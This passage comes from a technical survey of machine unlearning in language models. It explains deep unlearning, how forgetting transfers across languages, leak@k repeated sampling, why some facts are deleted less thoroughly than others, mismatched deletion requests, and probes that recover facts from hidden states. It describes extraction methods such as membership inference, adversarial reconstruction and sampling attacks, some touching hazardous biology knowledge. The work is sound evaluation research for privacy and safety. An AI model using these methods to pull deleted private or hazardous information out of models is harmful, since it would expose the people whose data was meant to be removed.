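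No penalty on the target sentence need affect the other two, which are true statements about other relationships. They may even be in the retain set, in which case training actively protects them. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter goal, deep unlearning. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and Ω(·) everything that follows from a set of facts under a fixed list of rules. A method deeply unlearns a target t if

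t ∉ Ω(K ∖ U)

In words, nobody can derive t from what is left. A developer would like to achieve this at the smallest cost, so they define a minimal set M, a set of facts whose removal makes t underivable and which contains no fact that could safely stay. A target usually has several such sets. The score, called recall, uses whichever one the method came closest to removing:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ M| / |M| over all minimal sets M

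If the family consisted only of the three facts above, the minimal sets would be the target plus the fact about the husband, or the target plus the fact about the father. Removing just the target gives a recall of one half. Removing all three facts gives a recall of 1 but removes one fact unnecessarily, a loss that a separate accuracy score measures.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They used gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods to try to remove a single relationship from each of four models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B. The methods could remove that relationship without much damage to other facts. But removing enough to prevent it from being deduced also destroyed more than 20 per cent of the unrelated facts. Results were better on the larger models, which the team attributes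 to those models having learned the connections between facts better.

Later work questions the fixed rules because facts often make another fact likely without proving it, as a person's bus route makes an address likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) extracts from the model a network of facts related to the target. A stronger language model, acting as an adversary, then uses the network to try to infer what is missing. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues that TOFU and MUSE never check whether related knowledge can reconstruct a target, and treats the problem as tracing back from the target to the premises that a developer would have to remove.

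Deep unlearning requires more than the retraining standard. If the sentences about Xavier Ross come from documents outside the forget set, a retrained model would still have learned both, and Camila's child would be just as easy to deduce. A model that fails the deduction test may therefore have had exactly the right information removed. The test suits the different aim of keeping a fact from anyone who questions the model. Dr Hale would want that kind of protection, since someone could identify her practice from the number 12 bus whether or not the bus timetable was in the forget set.

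### Another language

A translation states the same fact in almost entirely different tokens. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues translated TOFU into nine other languages and trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on all ten versions. They then unlearned two invented authors in one language at a time and tested the model in every language.

One of their methods, GradDiff, is gradient ascent with a retain loss. The table shows the results of unlearning in English. Each figure is the per-token probability of the correct answer after unlearning divided by the probability before, so 1 means no change.

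| Measure | English | French | Korean | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, forget set | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GradDiff, retain set | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| NPO, forget set | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

GradDiff eliminated the English answers but affected the Hindi ones only slightly more than it affected Hindi answers about authors the model should have kept. NPO hardly affected the Hindi answers. These figures are per token, so they understate the change in whole sentences. If a ratio of 0.88 applied evenly across a 20-token answer, the probability of that exact answer would drop to about 8 per cent of its old value, though the model may still state the fact in other words.

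In TOFU, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the author from the rephrasing example, won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After unlearning with GradDiff in English, the model answered an English question about his awards with an invented "Pearl of the Persia" prize, but it named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

Some of the forgetting did carry over between languages, and Farashah and colleagues found that grammatical similarity was the best predictor of this. Grammatical distance had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 with the probability left after unlearning, which accounts for only about 12 to 16 per cent of the variation. The transfer could also depend on its direction. With a version of GradDiff that holds the model closer to its original behaviour, unlearning in English left a ratio of 0.38 in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left 0.20 in English.

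Because the model was trained on all ten translations, whether a correct answer in French counts as a failure depends on what the request covers. If the forget set is only the English text, a model retrained without it would still have read about the authors in nine other languages and should be able to answer in French. The French answer is a failure if the request is to forget the authors in every language, as a privacy request presumably would be. Training on every translation also leaves open what would happen to a fact that a model had read only in English and could recall in French. The English and French answers might then depend on more of the same parameters, and a penalty on one might spread further to the other.

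Farashah and colleagues found much wider transfer between languages when they tried to remove national stereotypes instead of facts. After training in English, the model chose fewer stereotyped answers in all the languages and chose "Unknown" more often. The training rewarded neutral replies as well as penalising stereotypes, and a general tendency to choose "Unknown" may transfer more easily than the loss of one author's biography. The model's initial bias also differed between languages, so the amount of transfer is hard to measure.

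### Asking more than once

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Chatbots usually sample instead, so a token with a probability of 5 per cent appears about one time in twenty. A penalty can lower the probability of a correct answer enough for the model to pass a greedy test, while leaving it high enough for sampling to produce the answer regularly.

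If each answer has a probability q of leaking the fact, and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one leak in k answers is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If q, the chance that any one answer leaks, is 5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak in 20 answers is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Over 128 answers, it exceeds 99.8 per cent.

A model can leak a fact even when the whole sentence is unlikely at the start. As in the Ortiz example, a penalty can fall on "She" and leave "Bergen" likely later in the sentence. Sampling occasionally picks "She" where greedy decoding never would, and the model then completes the fact with high probability. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in a model after unlearning, where one early token sharply raised the probability of the rest of the answer.

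They built a measure around the most revealing of several answers. Each answer gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how well it conveys the correct one, and

leak@k = the expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

When the score can only be 0 or 1, this is simply the probability of at least one leak. To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues generate n = 200 answers to each question, count the number c that leak, and calculate

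1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of possible batches with no leak. If 10 of the 200 answers leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak in a batch of 20 is 66 per cent. This is slightly above the 64 per cent from the simple formula because the batches come from a finite pool, and the difference averages out over repeated experiments.

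The next table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B after unlearning 10 per cent of TOFU. A separate model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and LoUK is another recent method.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
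| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 |

If every question were equally likely to leak, NPO's 0.206 chance of a leak in one answer would rise to almost 1 with 128 answers. It rises only to 0.745 because the leaks are concentrated in some of the questions. Suppose half the questions leak 10 per cent of the time and half never do. The average leak rate is 5 per cent, but the average chance of at least one leak in 20 answers is about 44 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if every question leaked 5 per cent of the time.

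The retrained model never saw the authors, yet given 128 attempts it produced an answer that counted as correct for 62 per cent of the questions. Most of the rise with k is therefore what guessing would produce. Repeated sampling is still informative, because NPO scores above the retrained model at every k in the table. NPO closed 69 per cent of the gap between the original and retrained models with one answer per question, but only 53 per cent with 128.

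BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model, which Reisizadeh and colleagues treat as better forgetting. But if the standard is to match the retrained model, scoring below it is also a discrepancy. A model that avoids the correct answer more reliably than one guessing without the knowledge must have some information about which answer to avoid, unless its answers have become vague or garbled.

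One of their examples shows how a guess can look like a leak. A BBC article in MUSE reports that bus 669 will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. When asked for the new number, an NPO model gave an irrelevant sentence about debris under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 sampled answers contained "669", as did one of the retrained model's 64. The question mentions route 666, which makes 669 a plausible guess.

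Someone computing leak@k already knows the correct answer and can pick it out of the samples, but a stranger who gets 64 different bus numbers doesn't know which one to believe. Repeated sampling is more dangerous when the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong one, when the stranger can check the answers, or when one appearance is enough to do harm, as with a private photograph's caption or a page of copyrighted text.

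Sampling settings strongly affect leakage. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices, and top-p restricts it to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. If "I" has a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "She" has 0.05, setting p to 0.2 leaves only "I" as an option. On TOFU, with p at 0.2, leakage stayed nearly flat however many answers the team drew, even at a high temperature. With p at 1, it rose even at a low temperature. A company can choose a low threshold for its own chatbot, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can choose another.

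In the team's tests on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, an NPO model picked the right option on biology questions 26 per cent of the time under every sampling setting, about the rate of chance. When the testers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it in more than 90 per cent of cases. Without any options it wrote gibberish, which scored zero for leakage. That score doesn't show whether the model has lost its knowledge of biology or can no longer put it into a sentence.

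## Why some topics are deleted more thoroughly than others

A developer usually applies the same penalty, number of training steps and stopping rule to everything in a forget set, but the facts in it can still disappear to very different degrees. Biased deletion is removal that is systematically more thorough for some topics, people or kinds of data than for others. The term does not refer to removing social bias from a model. The literature has no settled name for the problem, and researchers have studied parts of it as frequency effects, risks to minorities or misaligned forget sets. Some distinguish under-forgetting, which leaves target knowledge in place, from over-forgetting, which damages knowledge that should have stayed.

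### One wording against five

Suppose a chatbot states each of two facts correctly 95 per cent of the time. It uses only one sentence to state Lena Ortiz's birthplace, an obscure fact, but five different sentences to state the capital of France, each with a probability of 19 per cent. Wrong answers and refusals make up the other 5 per cent in each case. A developer sets the probability of one correct sentence about each fact to zero and scales up the probabilities of all the other answers proportionally.

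| | Ortiz's birthplace | Capital of France |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sentence, before | 95% | 19% |
| Fact in any wording, before | 95% | 95% |
| Listed sentence, after | 0% | 0% |
| Fact in any wording, after | 0% | 94% |

The four unlisted sentences about France hold 76 of the remaining 81 percentage points, or 94 per cent. No sentence naming Bergen remains for Ortiz. Both listed sentences score zero, so a test of only those sentences would show complete success for both facts.

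More generally, suppose a model gives a fact with total probability q, in m equally likely wordings, and the developer deletes k of them. The probability of the fact afterwards is

q(m − k) / (m − kq)

In the example with two wordings, deleting one leaves the fact with a probability of 90 per cent. Deleting four of the five sentences about France still leaves 79 per cent, so deleting more sentences achieves little until nearly all of them are gone. These figures assume that the probabilities of the remaining sentences are all scaled up by the same factor. Gradient ascent can remove less of the fact than this, because it favours the likeliest rewordings. It can also remove more, if the penalty carries over to those rewordings.

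Whether the surviving fact counts as a failure depends on the forget set, since a retrained model may know the fact from other texts. For a target t, the quantity to compare is therefore

gap(t) = K(unlearned model, t) − K(retrained model, t)

where K is some measure of how well a model knows t, such as its chance of stating t in any wording. Deletion is biased when the gap differs systematically between groups of targets. In the example, that requires a forget set containing every text that gives either fact.

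### Facts that the model has read more often

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested whether facts that appear more often in the training data are harder to remove. They invented 10,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program turned these details into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from 50 templates. About a sixth of the people were in a frequent group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, and another sixth were in an infrequent group.

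The team trained four GPT-2-type models from scratch, with 20 million to 210 million parameters. The training data contained all the biographies, plus questions and answers about half of the people. Nobody in that half belonged to the frequent or infrequent group. By the end of training, the models could complete almost every biography and scored about 80 per cent on questions about the people for whom they had seen only biographies.

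Krishnan and colleagues then penalised the answers to questions about one group, but not the biographies. This let them test the same fact in two ways, by asking which company someone worked for or by giving the model the start of a biography to complete with the employer. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent brought the question score below 20 per cent for both groups. The biography completion score also fell, but it stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group than for the other.

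The team reports no retrained model, but one is hardly necessary for this comparison. The program assigned employers at random, so a model that had never read the biographies would do equally badly on both groups. The groups also started from similar scores. The extra 20 points therefore reflect how much knowledge unlearning left behind, and testing with questions alone would not have revealed them.

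The experiment doesn't show whether repetition or variety protected the frequent facts. Each extra copy of a biography used newly chosen templates, so those facts appeared more often and in more wordings. Repeating the same biography text ten times would have separated the two effects.

SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the answer's length, showed the same pattern. Refusal training did not, because it deleted hardly anything. Biography completion stayed above 98 per cent for both groups.

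With gradient ascent and SimNPO, larger models suppressed the question answers more effectively and kept more of the biographies. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete removal gets harder as models grow. But they trained the two larger models with less than half the learning rate of the smaller ones and a slightly higher weight on the retain loss. Both choices could help preserve the biographies, so model size may not account for the whole trend.

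### Real facts in a larger model

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other. China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times, compared with about 44,000 times for Aruba and Oranjestad. They sorted capitals, book authors and a mixed set of Wikipedia facts into three bands by this count. In each set, the median count in the top band was more than 100 times that in the bottom band. They made the model unlearn either the top or the bottom band and used the middle one as the retain set.

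For a similar loss of general ability, the model kept more of the frequent facts than the infrequent ones when it had to answer reworded questions. Even when it stopped giving those answers, the facts still showed up in a second test. The team showed the model a question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. Frequent facts never scored below 99 per cent on this test. Infrequent facts scored lower on both tests throughout.

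The true-or-false test asked the model to judge only correct answers, so a model that tended to choose "True" would score highly without knowing the facts. At least one worked example in the prompt was also mislabelled, with "No" marked as a false answer to the question of whether sharks are mammals. These flaws make the 99 per cent hard to interpret on its own, but they applied equally to frequent and infrequent facts, so they don't readily explain the difference between the two.

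Real facts differ in more than frequency. Beijing is connected to many other facts the model has learned about China, and its name may split into fewer tokens than Oranjestad's. The invented biographies avoid this problem, and the OLMo results make it more likely that the pattern holds beyond small models trained on artificial text.

The two kinds of test gave different results for damage as well as forgetting. As unlearning proceeded, OLMo's generated answers to unrelated questions got worse, especially when the prompt contained no examples, but its scores on two standard tests that compare the probabilities of given options did not fall. An evaluator who relied on generated answers would therefore find more forgetting and more damage than one who relied on probabilities. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that unlearning mainly damages the skill of answering questions, which would explain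 both results. If so, part of what looks like forgetting is a loss of that skill, and the remaining knowledge is greatest for the facts that appear most often in the model's training data.

### Rare personal details

In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning left minority groups at greater privacy risk. They suspected that unusual personal data would be harder to remove because earlier privacy research had found that models often memorise outliers more strongly. Most unlearning tests choose the forget set at random, so they include few outliers.

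They worked with about half a million emails from employees of Enron, an American energy company. Many of the emails contain phone numbers, whose first three digits, the area code, indicate a place. The Houston code, 713, occurs 135,307 times, and the code 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, occurs once. Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of equal size:

- emails chosen at random
- the same emails with only the area code changed to 484
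- real emails with the rarest area codes

Only the area code changes, so any difference between the original and altered emails must come from those three digits. The real emails with rare codes show how large the problem is in unaltered text, but they may differ from typical emails in other ways.

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on each version, unlearned the forget set, and ran membership inference, which guesses from a model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. The simplest attack assumes that texts with a low loss were in the training data. Its success is measured by the AUC, the probability that a random email from the forget set looks more familiar to the model than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The leakage score compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

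leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

A score of zero means the attack does equally well on both models. If the AUC is 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.6 for the unlearned one, the leakage is 0.2. A negative score means the forget set looks less like training data under the unlearned model than under the retrained one, which is a sign of over-forgetting. The table gives the scores for GPT-2 under the simplest attack.

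| Treatment | Random emails | Same emails with code 484 | Emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| More training of the last layers on kept emails | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 |
| Last layers retrained from scratch on kept emails | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

Wei and colleagues tested three datasets, two models and three attacks, and found that rare data leaked at least 20 per cent more than random data in most cases. Their results for email domains and the years of court judgments were similar to those for area codes.

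Altered emails already leaked 49 per cent more than the originals before any unlearning. Gradient ascent then cut leakage by 53 per cent for random emails, 51 per cent for altered emails and 63 per cent for real emails with rare codes. By this measure, the token penalty removed about the same share from each group, or more from the rarest. People with rare codes ended up less well protected mainly because they started out more exposed.

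Llama 2 was a partial exception. Gradient ascent overshot, with scores of −0.56 for random emails, −0.43 for the altered ones and −0.46 for real emails with rare codes. Wei and colleagues measure leakage by distance from zero, and by that measure the rare data leaked less. But because the scores are negative, the smaller distance means that gradient ascent appears to have removed less of the emails with rare codes, relative to retraining, than of the random ones.

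### Recall and recognition

Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts were deleted less thoroughly, while Wei and colleagues found this for rare data. These findings don't conflict, because the two experiments defined "frequent" differently and used different measures of what was left.

| | Krishnan and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | How often the model reads the same fact | How common a detail is among different people |
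| How the model learned it | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning on emails |
| What the test measures | Whether the model can supply the fact | Whether its outputs show that it saw the text |
| More is left of | Frequently repeated facts | Rare details |

An area code may occur in only one email, but the model trains on that email as many times as on any other. If a developer removes 100 random emails and retrains the model, it still trains on thousands of others with Houston numbers and continues to predict 713. But if those 100 emails contained the only examples of 484, the retrained model has no examples from which to learn to predict that code. An unlearned model that retains even a slight preference for 484 will then look different from the retrained one.

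A model may retain too little of a text to recite a phone number from it, but enough for a membership test to detect that the text was in its training data. Suppose Dr Hale's address appears on 200 web pages, while one of her patients appears in a single email containing an unusual phone number. After the same unlearning procedure, the chatbot might still state Dr Hale's address, which is a problem of recall. It might be unable to give the patient's number, but a membership test might still reveal that the email was in the training data, which is a problem of recognition.

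The difference in training could also matter, because a fact can appear in many contexts during pretraining, whereas the Enron models were trained on a fixed set of emails five times. Neither team varied repetition and rarity together in one model and measured both recall and membership, so the effect of each training method remains uncertain. Still, the results are compatible, and they show that common data is neither always harder nor always easier to remove.

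### Requests that don't match what the model knows

A person who asks for deletion usually can't see what the model has memorised, so the request may not match it. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch forget-set misalignment. For example, Dr Hale might list her address but not her mobile number, though the model has memorised both. She might also list her date of birth, which the model has never learned.

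Kim and colleagues tested both mistakes with 20 of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, the model had learned five facts that the request listed and five that it left out. A broader version of the request added five facts that the model had never seen. The table shows the model's average probability for the correct answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent. Before unlearning, all three figures were above 99 per cent.

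| Facts tested | Request lists only known facts | Request adds unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known and listed | 31% | 29% |
| Known but not listed, same authors | 62% | 38% |
| Facts about other authors | 66% | 41% |

With the narrower request, the model's recall of unlisted facts about an author fell only slightly more than its recall of facts about people nobody had asked to remove. The request had not removed the authors from the model, and the drop in recall of unlisted facts was mostly general damage. Adding the unknown facts hardly improved the removal of the listed ones, but it made the damage to other authors much worse.

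The team explains this with the similarity of gradients. If gradient ascent on a forget set F takes a small step of size η, the change in the loss on any other set D is approximately

change in loss on D ≈ η × (g_F · g_D)

where g_F and g_D are the gradients of the ordinary loss on the two sets. A large positive product means that penalising F also damages D. For facts the model had learned, the product with the retain set was small. For facts it had never learned, the product was much larger throughout the run. With no specific memory to weaken, the penalty instead changed parameters that the model also uses to answer other questions.

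Kim and colleagues propose querying the model about a person and building the forget set from its answers. They break the answers into single facts, ask follow-up questions, and drop claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently. On TOFU, 54 per cent of the resulting forget set still fell outside what the model had learned, compared with 91 per cent when a language model recalled facts about the person without these steps. Even a request written with the model's help can therefore be a poor match for what the model has learned. A requester who knows less about the training data would presumably do worse.

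### Songs and books

Copyright requests have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a famous work appears in many places in the training data. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLEANSLATE, a benchmark built from 4,616 American chart songs and 50 books. The task is to stop a model from reproducing chosen works word for word while preserving its ability to answer questions about them and to reproduce other works.

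A search of a collection of training text for exact matches to Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" found five-word matches covering 94 per cent of the lyrics and 25-word matches covering 56 per cent. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Copies and fragments of the lyrics appear in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Deleting the official lyrics page would leave most of these sources in place.

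Text that helps a model reproduce a song can be older than the song. About 20 per cent of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched runs of seven words in a collection that predates the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If a model can continue those lines, its owner can't remove the ability by finding copies of the song.

To compare ways of choosing a forget set, Jha and colleagues tried to make each of six models forget 50 works that it could reproduce. They divided every work into 200-character passages and counted a passage as extractable if the model, given the first half, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact second half. They built two forget sets by searching training collections for related documents, one by keywords and the other by exact matches. For comparison, a third set contained the test passages themselves, which a developer answering a real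 request might not think to list.

The table shows average results for three of the models. "Keyword search" used a large sample of pretraining text. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the scores of the target tokens lowered. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set.

| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works | Fewer extractable passages, other works |
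|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 11% | 19% |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98% | 84% |
| Keyword search | RMU | 33% | 36% |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 85% |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84% |
| Test passages | RMU | 68% | 66% |

SimNPO with keyword search suppressed more of the works that should have stayed than of those it was meant to remove. Listing the exact test passages instead removed the target works but also severely suppressed the works that should have stayed. Keyword search did find useful text, since the same forget sets produced almost complete suppression with UNDIAL. Every combination of method and forget set either suppressed most of the other works or left much of the target.

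The forget sets also differed in size, and Jha and colleagues ran a fixed number of passes over each, so larger sets led to more updates. Some of the differences between search methods may therefore reflect the amount of training rather than the choice of text. The published averages over 50 works show that the same request can lead to very different deletions depending on who turns it into a forget set, and how, but not whether the most widely quoted songs took longest to delete.

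### How the training text presented a fact

Frequency is only one property of the text a model learns from. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) varies only how the facts are presented. It extends TOFU and the invented family used in the test of deep unlearning. The models learned each fact from either one text or three paraphrases. The team then tried to remove some of the facts and measured how well the models could still complete descriptions that were in neither the training nor the unlearning data.

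Facts were harder to remove without harming the retained facts when the model had learned the former from three paraphrases and the latter from one. Reversing this arrangement made removal easier. This fits the example of Ortiz and France, where a fact with more wordings survives the loss of one wording. Repetition may also have contributed, because a fact with three paraphrases appears in three training texts instead of one.

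However, removal was more selective when every fact had three paraphrases than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues had considered this possible because earlier work suggested that varied wording helps a model store facts in a more structured way. If the wordings of a fact depend on the same internal record, penalising one should affect the others more. How well a fact survives therefore depends on whether the model connects its wordings and how it learned the facts that should stay, as well as on the number of wordings in the training data.

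Wu and colleagues also varied which facts appeared together in the training text. In some training sets, a single paragraph about a person mixed facts to remove with facts to keep, as a biography might include both a home address and a list of awards. Removing individual facts from such paragraphs was difficult. Removal was easier when each fact had its own sentence, and also when the request covered everything in the paragraph.

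A request to remove someone's entire biography may therefore work better than a request to remove only the private part. This puts people with a public career at a disadvantage because their private details are more likely to share a paragraph with facts the model should keep. Wu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models and left open whether pretraining has the same effect.

### Distance from the target topic

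Over-forgetting also varies with the subject. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark for mapping over-forgetting, with 25 facts to forget on each of four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. A direct question might ask how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle's name. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming the shuttle.

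The facts the model should retain fall into 16 tiers, ordered by distance from the topic. Tier 0 contains other facts about the same subject, such as the year of Challenger's first flight. Later tiers cover related subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia, and then more distant accidents and space missions. Separate questions cover general knowledge.

Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget the Challenger disaster using only direct questions and a retain set without tier 0. A fact counted as known if the model gave it in response to any version of the question. JensUn is the only method in the table that trains the model towards a refusal. All figures are percentages of facts still known or questions answered correctly.

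| Method | Forget: direct | Forget: reverse | Retain: tier 0 | Retain: tiers 1–5 | Retain: tiers 6–15 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 100 | 44 | 36 | 48 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 8 | 0 | 14 | 19 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 92 | 16 | 21 | 38 | 85 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 0 | 38 | 45 | 84 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 43 | 88 |

NPO removed most answers to direct questions, but reversed questions still recovered 92 per cent of the facts. The same model also lost 64 per cent of its correct answers in tier 0, 42 per cent in tiers 1 to 5, 20 per cent in tiers 6 to 15 and about 1 per cent in general knowledge. A developer who checked only direct questions and general knowledge would have missed most of the under-forgetting and the damage.

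Reverse questions may overstate how much knowledge remains. Someone who has forgotten the 73 seconds could still guess which shuttle broke apart after liftoff, and SUITE has no retrained model to measure how often such guesses succeed. Each fact also changes the forget score by four points, because there are only 25. But one or two lucky guesses cannot explain the difference between 92 per cent for NPO and 8 per cent for GradDiff on the same questions.

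Some of the damage was tied to the word "Challenger" rather than to the subject. After unlearning, several models could no longer identify the first letter to appear twice in that word. RMU disrupted answers whenever "Challenger" was capitalised, but not when it was in lower case. Unlearning a topic could therefore also remove accurate answers about people or companies that share its name.

Better training data reduced both failures for most methods. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and retain examples closer to the topic, the share of facts that at least one question could draw out fell from 96 to 12 per cent for NPO and from 16 to 4 per cent for GradDiff. GradDiff's overall retain score rose from 24 to 45 per cent, while NPO's stayed at about 40 per cent. After RMU, every fact could still be drawn out by at least one question.

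Differences between the four topics are harder to interpret. Peleg and colleagues also developed their own refusal method and used it to remove the topics one after another. No facts about the first three topics came out afterwards, but 12 per cent of those about Britney Spears did. She was the last topic removed, so either the topic's content or its position could explain the difference.

### What the penalty itself contributes

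Some of these inequalities would occur with any approximate method, and others follow from how a token penalty works. Gradient ascent, for example, has less effect per step on answers the model gives a higher probability. A single step lowers the score of a listed answer by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate and p is the answer's probability. The score falls by 0.01η for an answer at 99 per cent, and by 20 times as much for one at 80 per cent.

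If the listed answer has only one alternative, lowering its probability from 99 to 50 per cent takes about 23 times as many small steps as lowering it from 80 to 50 per cent. NPO doesn't initially correct this, because every example starts with a weight of 1, whatever its probability. In real models, many optimisers rescale the updates to each parameter, which would reduce the imbalance, but the direction of the bias is still clear. In a mixed forget set, the penalty first acts most strongly on facts the model is unsure of, so a developer who stops when the average looks low enough may leave the best-known facts largely intact.

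At the other extreme, an answer that the model has never learned has a probability close to zero, so it receives almost the full push, even though retraining without a text that was never in the training data would change nothing. That strong push helps explain the damage from unknown facts in Kim and colleagues' experiment. They attribute the damage to the mismatch between the request and the model's knowledge rather than to the choice of method, but they analysed gradient ascent, which pushes hard on such answers.

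The extra exposure of rare data has a different cause. In the Enron experiment it existed before unlearning, and it remained when Wei and colleagues retrained the last layers on the kept emails, with no penalty on any token. This retraining removed 86 per cent of the leakage for random emails but only 64 per cent for real emails with rare codes, a larger gap than with gradient ascent. The earlier layers, which weren't retrained, had presumably kept more information about the unusual emails.

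Wording and context also affect methods that don't directly penalise tokens. Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing had the same effects with task vectors as with gradient ascent. A task vector is the change in a model's parameters when it trains intensively on the forget set, and subtracting it from the original model is meant to reverse that learning. RMU acts on internal activations, yet in SUITE it left more facts available to reverse questions than any other method. Task vectors and RMU both rely on a list of examples to define what to remove, so they can miss what the list leaves out even though they don't use a token penalty.

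An incomplete deletion request creates a bias that even full retraining can't correct. If Dr Hale lists the pages that give her address and overlooks one that gives her mobile number, a model retrained without the listed pages will still learn the number.

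## What remains inside the model, and how easily it comes back

Testing a model only by asking it questions can miss information in its earlier layers, because this examines only the output. Researchers look for that information in two ways. They check whether the fact is still present in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for a prompt, or they change the model slightly, for example with a little further training, and see whether the old answers return.

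Both kinds of test can give a positive result for a model that has lost the fact. Lena Ortiz's birthplace may be predictable from an activation because her name hints at it, and further training may teach the model her birthplace again. To rule this out, researchers need to run the same test on a model that never learned the fact. Most of the experiments below lack that comparison.

### Reading a fact from a hidden state

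A researcher can build a probe for birthplaces by recording the model's hidden states for many people and training a small classifier to predict each person's birth city from the hidden state alone. This doesn't change the model. If the probe predicts the birth cities of people outside its training data better than chance, the hidden states contain information about birthplaces.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses probes that generate whole answers. It was written by four of the researchers behind leak@k, the repeated-sampling measure, and is a different paper from the 2025 one on networks of related facts, which has the same main title. A language model normally computes token scores only from its last layer's hidden states. To build the probes, the team attached a separate output layer to each layer's hidden states, starting from a copy of the model's own output layer. They trained each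 probe on 80 per cent of the forget set's questions and tested it on the other 20 per cent.

On MUSE's news articles, models treated with NPO and two other methods reproduced almost none of the text, but probes at several layers still recovered a substantial amount. When asked what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model answered 2004, while the probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. The team found similar gaps between probes and outputs for TOFU's invented authors and for hazardous biology.

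The kind of probe affects the result. RMU, which scrambles activations, had looked secure under earlier probes that only answered multiple-choice questions, but it leaked much more when the probe wrote out the answer. A multiple-choice probe compares the scores of a few options at a single position, so a small disturbance there can defeat it while leaving the rest of the information readable.

The paper also offers a theorem on how the output and the hidden state can come apart. Softmax ignores any constant added to every score. Suppose that moving the hidden state in some direction v raises all the token scores by nearly the same amount. The probabilities then hardly change, so the output reveals very little of the information stored along v. If W is the table of output weights and every entry of Wv lies within ε of one common number, the theorem gives

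information about the fact in the output ≤ ε² × variance of the fact's signal along v

The amount of information in the hidden state has a lower limit that doesn't depend on W. A developer could therefore reduce ε to zero and still leave the fact in place.

The proof is flawed because it treats part of the hidden state as random noise independent of the prompt, which contradicts the paper's definition of the hidden state as a fixed function of the prompt. The earlier example of a hidden state with two numbers makes the same general point without the proof, but only experiments such as the probes can show whether training hides facts in this way.

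A probe can also learn facts itself during training. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so one of these output layers has about 131 million weights. The team tested the probes on new questions to rule out memorisation, but TOFU has 20 questions about each author. If the team split the questions at random, a probe would have trained on about 16 questions about an author before answering the other four, and some of those answers overlap. A probe could also guess where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti comes from using his name alone.

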